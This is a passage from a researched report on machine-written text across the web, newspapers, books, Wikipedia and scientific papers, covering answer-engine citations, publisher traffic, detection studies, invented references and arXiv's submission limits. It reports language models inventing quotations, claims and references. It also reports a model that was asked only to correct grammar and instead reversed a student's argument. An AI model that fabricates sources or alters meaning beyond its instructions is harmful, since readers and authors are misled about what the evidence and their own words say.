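Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, tested four engines with 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. They retrieved the text of 19,154 cited pages and ran Pangram on it. About 16% of the pages were machine-generated, but the engines differed widely:

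| Answer engine | Share of cited sources that Pangram judged machine-generated |
|---|---|
| Copilot | 27.8% |
| Gemini | 14.7% |
| Perplexity | 9.4% |
| ChatGPT | 7.3% |

Copilot, which searches through Bing, also gave most of the answers that cited the Pravda network in the audit by Alyukov and colleagues. If Bing demotes such pages less than other search systems do, that would explain both results, but neither study tested this.

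The 16% figure is probably too low. The researchers also ran Pangram on 105 articles from seven sites that journalists had identified as machine-written, and it missed 31% of them. If it missed the same share of machine-written pages among those cited, the true figure would be about 23%. Most of the machine-generated pages came from obscure sites. The 25 most cited sites, led by Wikipedia, received 23.8% of all citations but supplied 2.9% of the machine-generated sources. A reader who asks about a common subject will therefore probably see less machine-generated text than one whose question only a few minor sites address.

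### Google's rule on mass-produced pages

In March 2024 Google added "scaled content abuse" to its spam policy. The rule forbids producing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings instead of helping users, whether people or machines write them. A companion rule forbids buying expired domains to exploit their reputation, as the new owner of CGS.org may have done. Neither rule forbids machine-generated text itself.

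Google announced the next month that its changes had reduced low-quality, unoriginal content in its results by 45%. It did not publish the data, and there is little outside evidence. Graphite's *AI Content & Search*, based on results from about two months after the rule took effect, found that 12% of ranked articles were more than half machine-written. The 14% figure from June 2025 came from a different detector, and the researchers doubt that the difference is meaningful. No comparable figure exists from before the rule, so the two studies can't show whether it worked. They do suggest that the share of machine-written articles in Google's results did not keep growing during the following year.

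The earlier study also mentions well-known sites that grew quickly with machine-written pages and soon lost most of their traffic. These cases give publishers a reason for caution, but nobody has counted how many sites that grew this way kept their traffic.

### Clicks when a summary appears

In 2024, Google introduced AI Overviews, machine-written summaries that appear above the usual links. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. They made 68,879 different Google searches, 18% of which produced a summary. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of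 visits to pages without one.

The study doesn't prove that the summaries caused the whole difference. Google showed summaries for 60% of searches that began with a question word, but only 8% of searches of one or two words. Someone who types a newspaper's name wants to visit its site, while someone who asks for the boiling point of ethanol may be satisfied by a number on the results page, with or without a summary. The researchers also had to repeat the searches in April to see which ones produced summaries, so they probably misclassified some.

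Even if the summaries caused the entire drop, at that frequency they would have reduced total clicks by only about 8% (0.18 × 7/15). Publishers have since reported far larger losses. By the same arithmetic, a 40% fall would require a summary on about 86% of searches. News searches may differ from the average, and Google has expanded its AI features since Pew collected its data, including AI Mode, which answers in a conversation. But the figures suggest that something besides the summaries Pew observed is also reducing traffic, such as people asking chatbots instead of searching.

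### Visits to publishers

The largest set of traffic figures comes from Chartbeat, which measures visits to publishers' websites. Google search traffic to more than 2,500 news sites fell by a third in the year to November 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%*. *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that it fell by 40% at hundreds of publishers in the year to July 2026. Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) breaks down Chartbeat's figures by publisher size and defines small publishers as those with 1,000 to 10,000 page views a day.

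Total readership has fallen much less. Chartbeat's *Pageviews are down, but AI’s impact is complicated* puts the decline in all page views at 6% in a year, because more readers came through links within a site or in private messages. *Search Share Fell To 12% For North American Publishers* (Southern, 2026) reports that search supplies 12% of those publishers' page views. If search traffic had fallen 40% to reach that level, from 20 views to 12, a publisher would have lost 8 views for every 100 that remain, which is roughly consistent with the 6% decline.

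| Measure | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Google search visits, over 2,500 news sites | November 2024 to November 2025 | −33% |
| Google search visits, hundreds of publishers | July 2025 to July 2026 | −40% |
| Search visits, small publishers | Two years to early 2026 | −60% |
| Search visits, medium publishers | Two years to early 2026 | −47% |
| Search visits, large publishers | Two years to early 2026 | −22% |
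| All page views on publishers' sites | One year | −6% |
| US visits to top news sites | November 2024 to August 2026 | −30% |

The last row comes from a chart by the analytics company Similarweb in *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026). Its starting month, November 2024, had a US presidential election and was the peak of the series, so some decline was likely anyway. The same problem affects the first row. *Global publisher Google traffic dropped by a third in 2025* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that Google search traffic had fallen by 21% since May 2023. If traffic also fell by 33% in one year, it must have been about 18% higher in November 2024 than in May 2023. The 40% fall is harder to explain this way, because it runs from July to July and neither month had a presidential election.

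Google disputes the publishers' account. Its head of search, Liz Reid, describes the overall volume of clicks as "relatively stable" (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search*). Both sides could be right, because Google counts clicks to every kind of site, and people may now click more on forums, videos and shops and less on news. The number of searches may also have grown. If clicks per search fell by a third, 50% more searches would keep the total constant. But Silverio (2026) points out in *How Is AI Really Impacting Google?* that Google has released very little data about AI's effect on search, so outsiders can't check its claim.

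Publishers' own figures also need caution. DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, told the UK's competition regulator that click-through rates had fallen by "as much as 89%", which is its worst case rather than its average. Ziff Davis, a large American digital publisher, gave a more useful figure when it reported a 37% fall in referrals from Google (Rijo, 2026, *Ziff Davis loses 37% of Google traffic*).

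Some of the decline may have nothing to do with AI. Clarkson-Bennett (2026), in *Habitual Publisher Traffic Is Collapsing*, argues that direct visits to publishers' sites and searches for publishers by name had been falling for some time. Newer Chartbeat data, reported in *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers* (Southern, 2026), only partly supports this, since direct visits grew while search visits fell.

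Answer engines have not replaced the readers that publishers lost from search. Search Engine Land's *Small publisher search traffic fell 60% over two years* reports that visits from ChatGPT tripled but remained below 1% of publishers' traffic.

After improving its methods for excluding bots, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in October 2025 that human page views had fallen by roughly 8% compared with the same months of 2024. It blamed AI answers and social video, and warned that fewer visits could mean fewer volunteer editors and donors.

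The effect on new writing is clearer at Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated in 2024 that activity there had fallen by about 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release, relative to similar sites in Russia and China, where access to ChatGPT was limited. When someone asks a chatbot instead, there is no public answer for crawlers to collect.

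### The economics of a page

An invented example shows why fewer clicks favour machine writing. Suppose that a page appears in *N* searches, a fraction *c* of them lead to a visit, and each visit earns *v* dollars in advertising. If the page costs *K* dollars to produce, its profit is

$$\text{profit} = N\,c\,v - K$$

In this example, *N* is 100,000, *v* is 2 cents, and the two click rates come from Pew. The page costs $200 if a person writes it, or 10 cents if a language model does.

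| | 15% click rate | 8% click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising income | $300 | $160 |
| Profit on the human article | $100 | −$40 |
| Profit on the machine-written page | $299.90 | $159.90 |
| Searches needed to pay for the human article | About 67,000 | 125,000 |
| Searches needed to pay for the machine-written page | 34 | 63 |

The fall in clicks makes human-written articles unprofitable on subjects with between 67,000 and 125,000 searches, where advertising used to cover their cost. Below that range, advertising never covered it. The fall hardly affects machine-written pages, which are profitable on almost any subject that anyone looks up.

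Even if poor rankings cut the machine-written page's clicks to a tenth, it would still earn $16 at the lower click rate, or 160 times its cost. This weakens Graphite's explanation for the plateau in machine-written articles, unless Google removes such pages altogether or penalises the whole site.

The example overstates both pages' income in one respect, because Pew's rates cover clicks on any ordinary result and a single page receives only some of them. If a page received a third of those clicks, its income would fall from $100 at the higher rate to about $53 at the lower, and the human article would lose money in both cases.

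It also leaves out other sources of income. A subscriber may pay $100 a year because of a newspaper's reputation, and one invented quotation could cost the newspaper more than years of cheap articles would save. Machine-written sites seem to earn their money mainly from people who visit once. He and Govindan found subscription or donation links on 3.1% of them, compared with 8.6% of other sites, and newsletter or membership tools on 2.3%, compared with 7.1%.

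Income doesn't fall in strict proportion to traffic, either. In *'First tremors' of AI earthquake showing in digital revenue hit*, Tobitt (2026) reports that display advertising was the biggest source of growth among the British publishers surveyed by their trade association, although digital revenue weakened overall. Advertisers may pay more for each remaining visit.

In *Large Language Models as Search Engines*, Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025) describe the extreme case. If people get all their answers from language models, websites lose their visitors, their owners lose the reason to write, and the models lose their supply of new text. The example supports a narrower claim, that writing funded by search advertising is at risk, while writers paid by subscribers, employers or governments can continue. A corpus would lose consumer advice and how-to articles sooner than court rulings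 or research papers.

### Machine text in newspapers

Newspapers still publish far less machine text than the web as a whole. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of running the detector Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between June and September 2025. Pangram classified 5.2% of them as machine-generated and another 3.9% as a mixture of human and machine writing, or about 9% in total.

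Two of the researchers work for Pangram's maker, so outside checks matter. On a test set, the rival detector GPTZero agreed with 98.4% of Pangram's human verdicts but only 78.4% of its machine verdicts. The researchers attribute the lower figure to differences in how the two programs treat mixed text. Pangram raised few false alarms on opinion articles from before December 2022, flagging only 5 of 5,029.

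Small newspapers used language models much more than large ones. Machine text appeared in 9.3% of articles at papers with a circulation below 100,000 and 1.7% at larger ones. It was most common in weather reports (27.7%) and least common in coverage of war (4.3%) and crime (5.2%). Among newspaper owners, the share exceeded 15% at Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media but stayed below 1% at Hearst. The share was 31% for articles in languages other than English, mostly Spanish. Machine translation doesn't seem to explain this, because the detector was less likely to flag English articles after they were machine-translated.

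Model use at small newspapers matters for rare facts because a local paper may be the only written source on a council meeting or a school closure. The researchers checked 100 articles that Pangram had labelled machine-generated and found at least one made-up claim in 41, compared with 5 of 100 labelled human. Typical errors were invented quotations and wrong statistics or dates. The researchers did not match the articles by newspaper or subject, so some of the difference may reflect small newsrooms with few editors, but the gap is very large.

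In the summer of 2025, Pangram flagged machine text in 4.6% of opinion pieces at The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal, compared with 0.7% of their news articles. Most of the flagged opinion pieces mixed human and machine text, and many were by guests such as politicians and executives. Pangram almost never flagged pieces by regular columnists.

Ansari, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Automation*, found a similar pattern in opinion articles from 2020 to 2024. They counted an article only if at least two of three detectors flagged it as fully machine-written. The share of articles that met this test rose about tenfold at local papers after ChatGPT's release and much less at major ones. A tenfold rise from a tiny share can still mean few articles, and some of the earliest flags must be false positives.

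Readers seldom learn when a newspaper has used AI. Russell and colleagues examined 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and only seven disclosed the use of AI. Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI use, 12 allowed it under stated conditions and two banned it. Disclosure can be as simple as a byline and a note. The Media Copilot, a trade site, credits "The Copilot", a generative AI writer, as an author of Abu-Fadel's posts about publishers' traffic, and says that editors revise its drafts.

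### Books, magazines and Wikipedia

Publications that accept work from anyone had to deal with machine-written submissions early. In February 2023 Clarkesworld, an American science fiction magazine, closed to submissions after receiving about 500 machine-written stories in under three weeks, alongside about 700 from people. Its editor, Neil Clarke, blamed people outside the field who promised easy money from AI writing. The magazine reopened the next month and refuses any story written with the help of a language model. Because it rejected the machine-written stories, very few could have reached a training corpus through the magazine, but its editors still had to read them.

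Booksellers have been more permissive. Since September 2023, Amazon's self-publishing service has required authors to tell the company, but not readers, when a model generated the text. It also limits new titles to three a day, which would still allow one account to publish over 1,000 books a year. Nobody outside Amazon knows how many of its books are machine-written. Originality.ai, which sells a detector, judged that 82% of 558 herbal remedy books published there in 2025 were probably machine-written, but herbal remedies attract quick, cheap guides, so this is weak evidence about self-published books in general.

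In 2024, Creston Brooks and colleagues found that detectors set to wrongly flag 1% of older English Wikipedia articles flagged about 5% of new ones. In August 2025, the English edition's volunteer editors adopted a rule that lets administrators delete a page without the usual discussion if it shows clear signs of unreviewed machine text, such as references that don't exist or a chatbot's reply to its user. The rule doesn't catch fluent machine-written articles with real references. Wikipedia's standards matter more than its size suggests, because developers give it extra weight in training and answer engines cite it more than any other site.

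### Licensing

Publishers can earn money by licensing their text to AI companies, even when no reader visits their sites. Sadeddine and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's agreement with News Corp, the owner of The Wall Street Journal, is worth $250 million over five years. But they argue that individual agreements suit only large publishers, since a blogger or a small newspaper can't negotiate with every AI company. Small publishers, which have lost the most search traffic, are therefore the least likely to receive this income.

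Google also offers some payment. Abu-Fadel reports that about 400 publishers, including CNN and the Financial Times, have joined its licensing pilot for news. The company is also reportedly testing payments for material used in AI Overviews and AI Mode, but the terms are not public. Publishers have had less success in court, where a US judge dismissed antitrust claims that Penske Media and the education company Chegg had brought over the summaries.

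Google also lets sites keep their content out of its AI features, and it expanded this option under pressure from the UK regulator. Opting out gives a publisher little bargaining power if Google can summarise a competitor's account of the same event. A publisher with exclusive reporting has more bargaining power, so licensing rewards text that a language model can't produce from existing pages.

### Writing for answer engines

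Publishers and companies also try to make answer engines mention them, which is called generative engine optimisation. Nobody has found a reliable method. Abu-Fadel reports that Ezra Eeman of the news publishers' association WAN-IFRA has seen "countless playbooks" with contradictory advice, and that the site engines cite most has changed from Wikipedia to Reddit and then to YouTube. Axios tests the engines with likely questions to see how often its journalism appears in the answers, but the same question can produce different sources each time.

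Better measurements may change this. In November 2026 ChatGPT began to share counts of mentions and clicks, according to *Core Update, ChatGPT Business Hub & AI Mode's New Model* (Southern, 2026). Publishers and people who produce pages by machine can use these counts to test which changes to a page work, as publishers have long done with search engines.

A hotel can gain a guest from a chatbot's recommendation even if the guest never visits the page it came from. A newspaper that lives on advertising gains nothing comparable from a mention, although Eeman thinks that frequent citations could help publishers negotiate licences. Sellers therefore have a stronger motive than such newspapers to write for answer engines. Allaham and Diakopoulos mention brands that promote machine-written lists of the "best" products, with their own ranked first. Such a list can be worth publishing even if no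 person reads it, and it can end up in training corpora as well as in chatbot answers unless its owner blocks training crawlers.

Honest publishers can benefit too. Eeman expects small outlets to appear in answers to local questions that few other sources can address. The first outlet to report a school closure may be the only source an engine can cite, but under current arrangements it would earn almost nothing from the answer.

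## Research papers: text analysis and publication records

Few research papers depend on search advertising, so the loss of clicks gives scientists little reason to stop writing. Universities and funders reward them for publishing, and language models help them publish faster. There is strong evidence that models now help to word most new biomedical papers. There is also evidence that more bad papers are being published, but only for particular kinds of paper, and the broadest study so far finds little change in research as a whole.

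### Counting papers by their vocabulary

*Most Biomedical Publications Show Signs of LLM-Assisted Writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) analyses 1.19 million papers from 2017 to 2025 in PubMed Central, an open archive run by the US National Institutes of Health. It estimates that by December 2025, 89% of new papers showed signs that a language model had written or edited some part of them.

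Instead of a detector program, the team used 379 words that became much more common in abstracts after ChatGPT's release, such as "delves", "potential" and "these". Each word serves as a crude detector, so the formula given earlier for the true machine share applies. Here *q* is the share of texts that contain the word, *f* the share that would contain it if nobody used a model, and *s* the share of model-assisted texts that contain it. The team estimated *f* by extending the word's trend from 2018 to 2022. Nobody can observe *s*, but it cannot be more than 1, so the share *p* of assisted texts satisfies

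$$p \ge \frac{q - f}{1 - f}$$

In December 2025, the word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, against the 33% expected without AI assistance. If every AI-assisted abstract contained "these", the assisted share would be 0.17/0.67, or 25%. This is a lower bound, because the share is higher if some assisted abstracts lack the word. If 70% of them contain it, the share is 0.17/(0.70 − 0.33), or 46%.

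To get closer to the true share, the researchers counted texts that contain at least one word from a set. If the set is large enough, nearly every assisted text contains at least one of its words, so *s* is close to 1 and the bound is close to the true share. If the set is too large, nearly every human text does too, and the estimate becomes unstable. The researchers tried sets of different sizes and kept the one that gave the highest bound with an acceptable standard error. In simulations, the result was always within two percentage points of the true share.

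Longer sections are more likely to contain traces of model-generated text, so the team also ran the analysis on random 255-word passages, about the length of an abstract.

| Part of the paper, December 2025 | Whole part | Random 255-word passage |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 68% | 67% |
| Introduction | 63% | 59% |
| Methods | 54% | 32% |
| Results | 58% | 46% |
| Discussion | 78% | 68% |
| Full paper, without the abstract | 89% | 40% |

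Authors seem to use models most when interpreting their findings and least when describing what they did. The 40% figure is more informative about a training corpus than the 89% figure, because a corpus consists of passages and a paper counts towards the 89% even if a model changed only one paragraph. The 40% is probably somewhat low, since a short passage edited by a model may contain no marker word. Weighting the four sections' figures by their typical lengths gives about 49%.

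These percentages don't distinguish fabricated research from real research whose English was corrected by a model. The differences between countries suggest that help with English is a common use. For all of 2025, the estimate was 37% for countries where most people are native English speakers and 72% for other countries, with South Korea at 85% and the UK at 28%.

The estimates assume that human vocabulary has followed its old trend. If scientists have picked up words from the models, the method counts their own writing as assisted. With the fixed word list that the team used to compare countries, 95% of papers in 2025 contained a marker word, against about 84% expected from the old trend, which gives an estimate of 68%. If imitation had raised the expected share to 90%, the estimate would fall to 50%. The simulations do not test this, because they keep human vocabulary constant. But some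 authors now avoid words such as "delves", which lowers the estimate, and a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley supports the general level, with over 70% of respondents saying they used models for help with writing.

### How wording can change while findings do not

Suppose a researcher writes, "The drug did not help these 40 patients", and a model turns this into, "These findings underscore the absence of any potential benefit in a cohort of 40 patients." The new sentence contains more of the marker words but reports the same result. A million such edits would change a field's vocabulary without changing its evidence. The marker words also remain a small part of the text. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) tracked 20 of them in papers on arXiv, the main server for preprints (papers posted before peer review) in physics, mathematics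 and computer science. Outside the abstracts, their share of the text more than doubled between 2015 and 2025, but only to about one word in 400.

An edit can also alter a claim without the author noticing. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three models revise essays about self-driving cars that 86 students had written in 2021. One student argued that America was perhaps not ready for the cars, because their advantages did not outweigh their drawbacks. Asked only to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku removed "perhaps" and reversed the comparison, so the student's reason contradicted the conclusion. A similar mistake in a paper's Discussion section could reverse the interpretation of a correct result.

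It is unknown how often this happens in research papers. The experiment used small, cheap models, and a scientist checking a paper has more to lose than a student. But the error shows that "only polishing" can be harmful, and counting marker words would not reveal such an error.

### More papers, and less informative prose

Easier writing seems to lead to more papers. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, examined 2.1 million preprints from arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science and law). They had GPT-3.5 rewrite old abstracts to identify the words it favoured, then assumed that authors had adopted a language model when those words first appeared in their abstracts. Adopters posted 36% more papers on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN than similar authors who had not adopted a model.

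The gains were larger for people who probably write English as a second language. Among researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, the increase ranged from 43% on arXiv to 89% on bioRxiv. For researchers with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries, it ranged from 24% to 46%.

The study does not prove that the models caused the increase. Researchers who are about to write several papers have more reason to try a model, and each additional abstract gives the detector another chance to flag them. Both effects would make adoption seem to coincide with a productive period. Still, the pattern across language groups is what we would expect if difficulty with writing had been limiting some researchers' output.

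The researchers also measured the complexity of the prose, using sentence length and syllables per word. More complex prose went with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference among papers without signs of assistance, but with a lower chance among assisted papers. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, showed the same reversal.

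Complex prose may indicate how much of a paper the model wrote. An author who lets a model draft everything will probably get more elaborate prose than one who asks it to fix a few sentences, and may also have less to report. Publication is also a rough proxy for quality, since the team could follow the preprints for at most 18 months. Even so, editors can no longer treat polished prose as evidence of careful work.

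The same study found that adopters cited a wider range of literature. They were 12% more likely to cite books, and the works they cited were about four and a half months younger and had slightly fewer citations. This counts against the fear that models send everyone to the same famous papers. The team's records of arXiv readers fit this result. After Microsoft added a chatbot to Bing in February 2023, people who came from Bing opened books 26% more often, relative to people who came from Google.

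The data end in June 2024, so the study covers the first 18 months of adoption, before models that reason at length or search the literature on their own were in wide use. Submissions to arXiv have roughly doubled since then, and the effects may be larger or different now.

### Template papers from open health data

A model saves researchers the most effort when the data are free and the analysis follows a standard procedure. The GRADE Working Group's *Do you Know Where Your Data are Coming From?* (2026) describes a study of such research, in which Spick and colleagues counted papers that used any of 36 large health datasets and compared the totals with a forecast from the trend before 2023. Nine datasets stood out, including NHANES, an American survey of health and nutrition, and UK Biobank. In 2025 researchers published about 11,600 more papers using these nine than forecast, roughly half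 of the year's total for those datasets.

Many of the papers have the same form, linking a predictor to a disease in some population using one of the datasets. Titles have become more alike. The word "trends" appeared in 69% of titles of papers using CDC WONDER, a US public health database, up from 20% in 2022.

The problem is partly statistical. Suppose researchers test 1,000 pairs of a nutrient and a disease that have no real connection. At the usual significance threshold of p < 0.05, about 50 pairs will appear to be linked by chance, and each can be the subject of a paper. A correction for multiple tests would remove most of them, but it requires someone to keep track of all 1,000 tests, which nobody does when many teams each publish one pair.

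The number of papers can exceed a forecast for reasons other than machine-generated text. A dataset may attract more users because it has grown or become easier to obtain, and paper mills, which sell fraudulent papers, used templates long before ChatGPT. Language models probably contributed, given the timing and the repetitive titles, but the study doesn't establish how much. Whatever its source, a surplus of chance findings is a problem for anyone who pools studies.

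### References to papers that do not exist

Invented references are a clearer sign of careless model use, because a language model can produce convincing titles for papers that don't exist. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports on an audit in *The Lancet*, led by Maxim Topaz. The auditors checked 97.1 million references in PubMed Central papers from January 2023 to February 2026 and found 4,046 fabricated ones, or about one in 24,000.

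| Period | Papers with at least one fabricated reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

Fabricated references rose from 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 51 per 10,000 at the end of 2025, which is the widely reported twelvefold increase. The share of papers affected rose about sixfold between the full years 2023 and 2025. Both increases are steep, but fabricated references were still rare at the end of 2025.

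In a 2025 paper on a type of urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references checked were invented, each fitted to the topic and attributed to real urologists. The rate of invented references was 57% higher in review articles than in other papers, which is worrying because readers use reviews to find the original studies. The auditors note that paper mills and changes in the archive's journal coverage may also have contributed to the rise.

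A second audit gives much higher rates. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for the titles of 111 million references in papers from arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central. Some real references fail to match because of misprints or obscure sources, so the team used the rate of unmatched references before ChatGPT as a baseline and attributed the later excess to language models. By August 2025 the excess was 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. The researchers estimate that the four collections gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025.

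For PubMed Central, Zhao and colleagues' figure of 0.27% is one reference in 370. The rate Topaz's team reported in *The Lancet* for the end of 2025 works out at about one in 7,600, so the two audits of the same archive differ by a factor of about 20. This is probably partly because Topaz's team started with the identifier attached to each reference and confirmed each fake individually, so an invented reference with no identifier could be missed. Zhao and colleagues would catch it, but their excess would also include references that were harder to match after 2022 for other reasons. Topaz's figure is therefore better read as a minimum, and Zhao's as a rough estimate of the total.

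Zhao and colleagues also found that the rise was spread across many papers rather than concentrated in a few very bad ones. On arXiv, the share of papers with a small proportion of unmatched references (up to a tenth) rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. Most of the authors probably had a real reference list and let a model add to it without checking. Papers with invented references also cited better-known researchers in their genuine references. This seems to contradict Kusumegi and colleagues' finding that adopters cite less famous work, but people who accept a model's suggestions unread may differ from people who use it to search.

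Existing checks catch few of these invented references. The team estimates that 79% of those submitted to arXiv pass moderation, although arXiv's moderators do not aim to check references. Among bioRxiv preprints later published in journals, 85% of the invented references remained in the published version.

An invented reference leaves a claim without the support it appears to have, even though it doesn't make the paper's own results false. Google Scholar now lists a growing number of works that exist only as citations in other papers, so a later author or model that looks one up may find apparent confirmation that it is real. Developers also train models on these open archives, so the invented titles can enter future corpora directly.

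### What reviewers look for

Models now write peer reviews as well as papers. Abdulhai and colleagues cite an analysis that found 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 were almost entirely machine-generated. They compared about 9,000 of these reviews with 9,000 written by humans, all for papers about language models, and had a model list the strengths and weaknesses mentioned in each.

Human reviewers named clarity as a strength in 17% of reviews, and the share was a quarter to a third lower in machine-written reviews. Human reviewers were also 58% more likely to criticise a lack of clarity and 32% more likely to comment on the work's relevance. Reproducibility came up more than twice as often in machine-written reviews as in human ones, and scalability (whether a method still works on larger problems) came up 84% more often.

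The effect on scores is small. The paper reports averages of 4.43 and 4.13, a difference of 0.3, although its abstract says machine-written reviews scored submissions a full point higher. If a model wrote one of a submission's four reviews, that would raise the submission's average by less than 0.1.

The change in criteria could matter more over time because authors learn what reviewers reward. A field whose reviewers ask about reproducibility might get more careful experiments, but it might also get fewer papers that address an important question clearly. The study covers one conference in one year, so it can't show which. If reviewers used models more often for some kinds of paper than for others, the papers themselves would also account for part of the difference in criteria.

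### Evidence that research has changed little

Bekkerman and colleagues looked for wider changes in word use across 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025 in computer science, mathematics, physics, health sciences and life sciences. Of 14,484 common words, 1,066 (about 7%) showed a change in their usage trend after 2022. Most of these, such as "underscore", became more common. Plain words such as "good" and "happen" became less common, while use of "delve" rose until 2024 and then fell.

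Measures closer to content mostly continued their earlier trends. Scientific terms make up a growing share of papers' vocabulary in all five disciplines, as they did before ChatGPT, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models are filling papers with empty prose. Computer science papers have been growing more alike in topic since well before 2022, and that trend has slowed slightly. Health and life science papers also seemed to become more alike after 2022, but most of that change disappeared when the team removed 105 stock phrases used in licences, data statements and lists of authors' contributions.

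One exception was the number of references per paper in the health sciences, which had been growing by 0.9 a year and now grows by 2.6. Another was research output from Asia, which accelerated in computer science, mathematics and physics. The team links both changes partly to language models.

The tests could easily have missed other changes, because each trend has only eleven yearly values, three of them after 2022, and the team set a strict threshold for counting a change. In physics, for example, the variety of words within a paper began to grow more than four times as fast, but the result narrowly missed the threshold and so counts as no change.

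Averages can also hide problems in a small part of the literature. The 11,600 surplus papers that Spick and colleagues found are less than 1% of the 1.5 million biomedical abstracts from 2024 mentioned in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025). A surplus of that size could overwhelm research on one dataset without noticeably changing any average for biomedicine. The measures also don't test whether a paper's conclusions are true. The study is good evidence against a sudden transformation of scientific writing, but it only weakly supports the claim that quality has held up everywhere.

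A study of a single field found more favourable results for LLM-assisted writing. In *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation*, Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026) used a classifier trained on abstracts and models' rewrites of them to identify assisted papers among 69,209 in health informatics. Compared with other recent papers, the assisted papers cited more works from a wider range of topics, and more of their first authors worked outside English-speaking countries. The assisted papers also gained citations at least as quickly in their first two years and appeared in journals with higher impact factors (a measure of how often other papers cite a journal).

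The assisted papers also stayed closer to the centre of their topics, which the researchers say could mean either clearer writing or less variety. The classifier may have produced some of this effect, because it picks out abstracts with similar wording, and such abstracts tend to lie close together in any comparison of texts. The team acknowledges that citations measure attention more than quality. But other researchers did not ignore the assisted papers, which suggests that such papers are not usually worthless.

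### Rules at journals and on arXiv

In 2023 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors and the Committee on Publication Ethics stated that an AI system cannot be an author and that researchers must declare its use. By January 2025, about 70% of the 5,114 leading journals that He and Bu examined had a policy on AI use. Nearly all of these policies required disclosure, and only 27 journals banned AI outright.

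He and Bu found that signs of machine wording grew at the same rate in journals with and without an AI policy. This does not necessarily mean the policies failed, since almost all the journals that require disclosure allow authors to use models for writing and editing. He and Bu also did not know when each policy began, so they could not compare the same journal before and after.

Disclosure is a fairer test of the rules, and by that test they have clearly failed. He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that 76 disclosed AI help with the writing. The disclosure rate had risen to 0.43% by early 2025, but they estimate that AI use was then about 40 times as common as disclosure. The search covered the methods and acknowledgements, so it missed statements elsewhere, such as in a cover letter to the editor, but these can hardly explain so large a gap.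 Authors may fear that disclosure will count against them, or may not think that correcting grammar requires it.

arXiv chose to restrict what people can post. On 31 October 2025 it stopped accepting review and position papers in computer science unless they had already passed peer review, citing a flood of machine-written ones. Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, tested that reasoning by running the detector Pangram on the titles and abstracts of a sample of papers. In 2025 it flagged 43.3% of reviews and 23.3% of other computer science papers.

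Reviews are more often machine-written, as arXiv said, but they are also much rarer. Elazar and Antoniak estimate 4,783 machine-written reviews in 2025, compared with 26,801 other machine-written papers. Multiplying their percentages by their totals for each type gives somewhat larger numbers, about 5,200 and 33,000, but either way, the other papers outnumber the reviews by about six to one. A flagged abstract doesn't mean that a model wrote the whole paper. When the researchers ran Pangram on the full text of 430 papers with flagged abstracts, it flagged only 58% of them.

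The rule also affects some fields more than others. Reviews and position papers make up 49% of arXiv's section on computers and society but only 2% of the one on computer vision. The researchers could examine only papers that moderators had accepted. If moderators were already rejecting many poor reviews, their workload was heavier than the posted papers suggest, which would strengthen arXiv's case for the rule.

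Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that arXiv received 9,869 papers in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Monthly submissions roughly doubled over the first eight years, then doubled again in the next two. The September 2026 papers generated almost 9,000 support requests for staff and volunteer moderators.

On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited every submitter to two papers a month while it works out better rules and tools. Rejected papers count towards the limit, and a person can have only three submissions in progress at once (Avasthi, 2026). The limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to everyone who wrote it, so the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round it by taking turns to submit.

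No figures yet show whether the limit has reduced submissions. It still allows 24 papers a year, so it will stop people who post in bulk but not an increase that comes from many researchers each writing one or two more papers than before. Avasthi objects that people working with AI can get from a question to a result in days, but how fast science becomes public now depends on how much time moderators have. That is a drawback for unusually productive researchers, although they can still post papers elsewhere.

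## Professional consensus: how it could shift, in models and in evidence so far

Doctors seldom change a treatment because of one paper. Other experts first collect and judge the studies on a question, then agree on advice. Weak or repetitive papers can shift what the profession believes only if they get through this process or if doctors bypass it.

### From a study to a treatment

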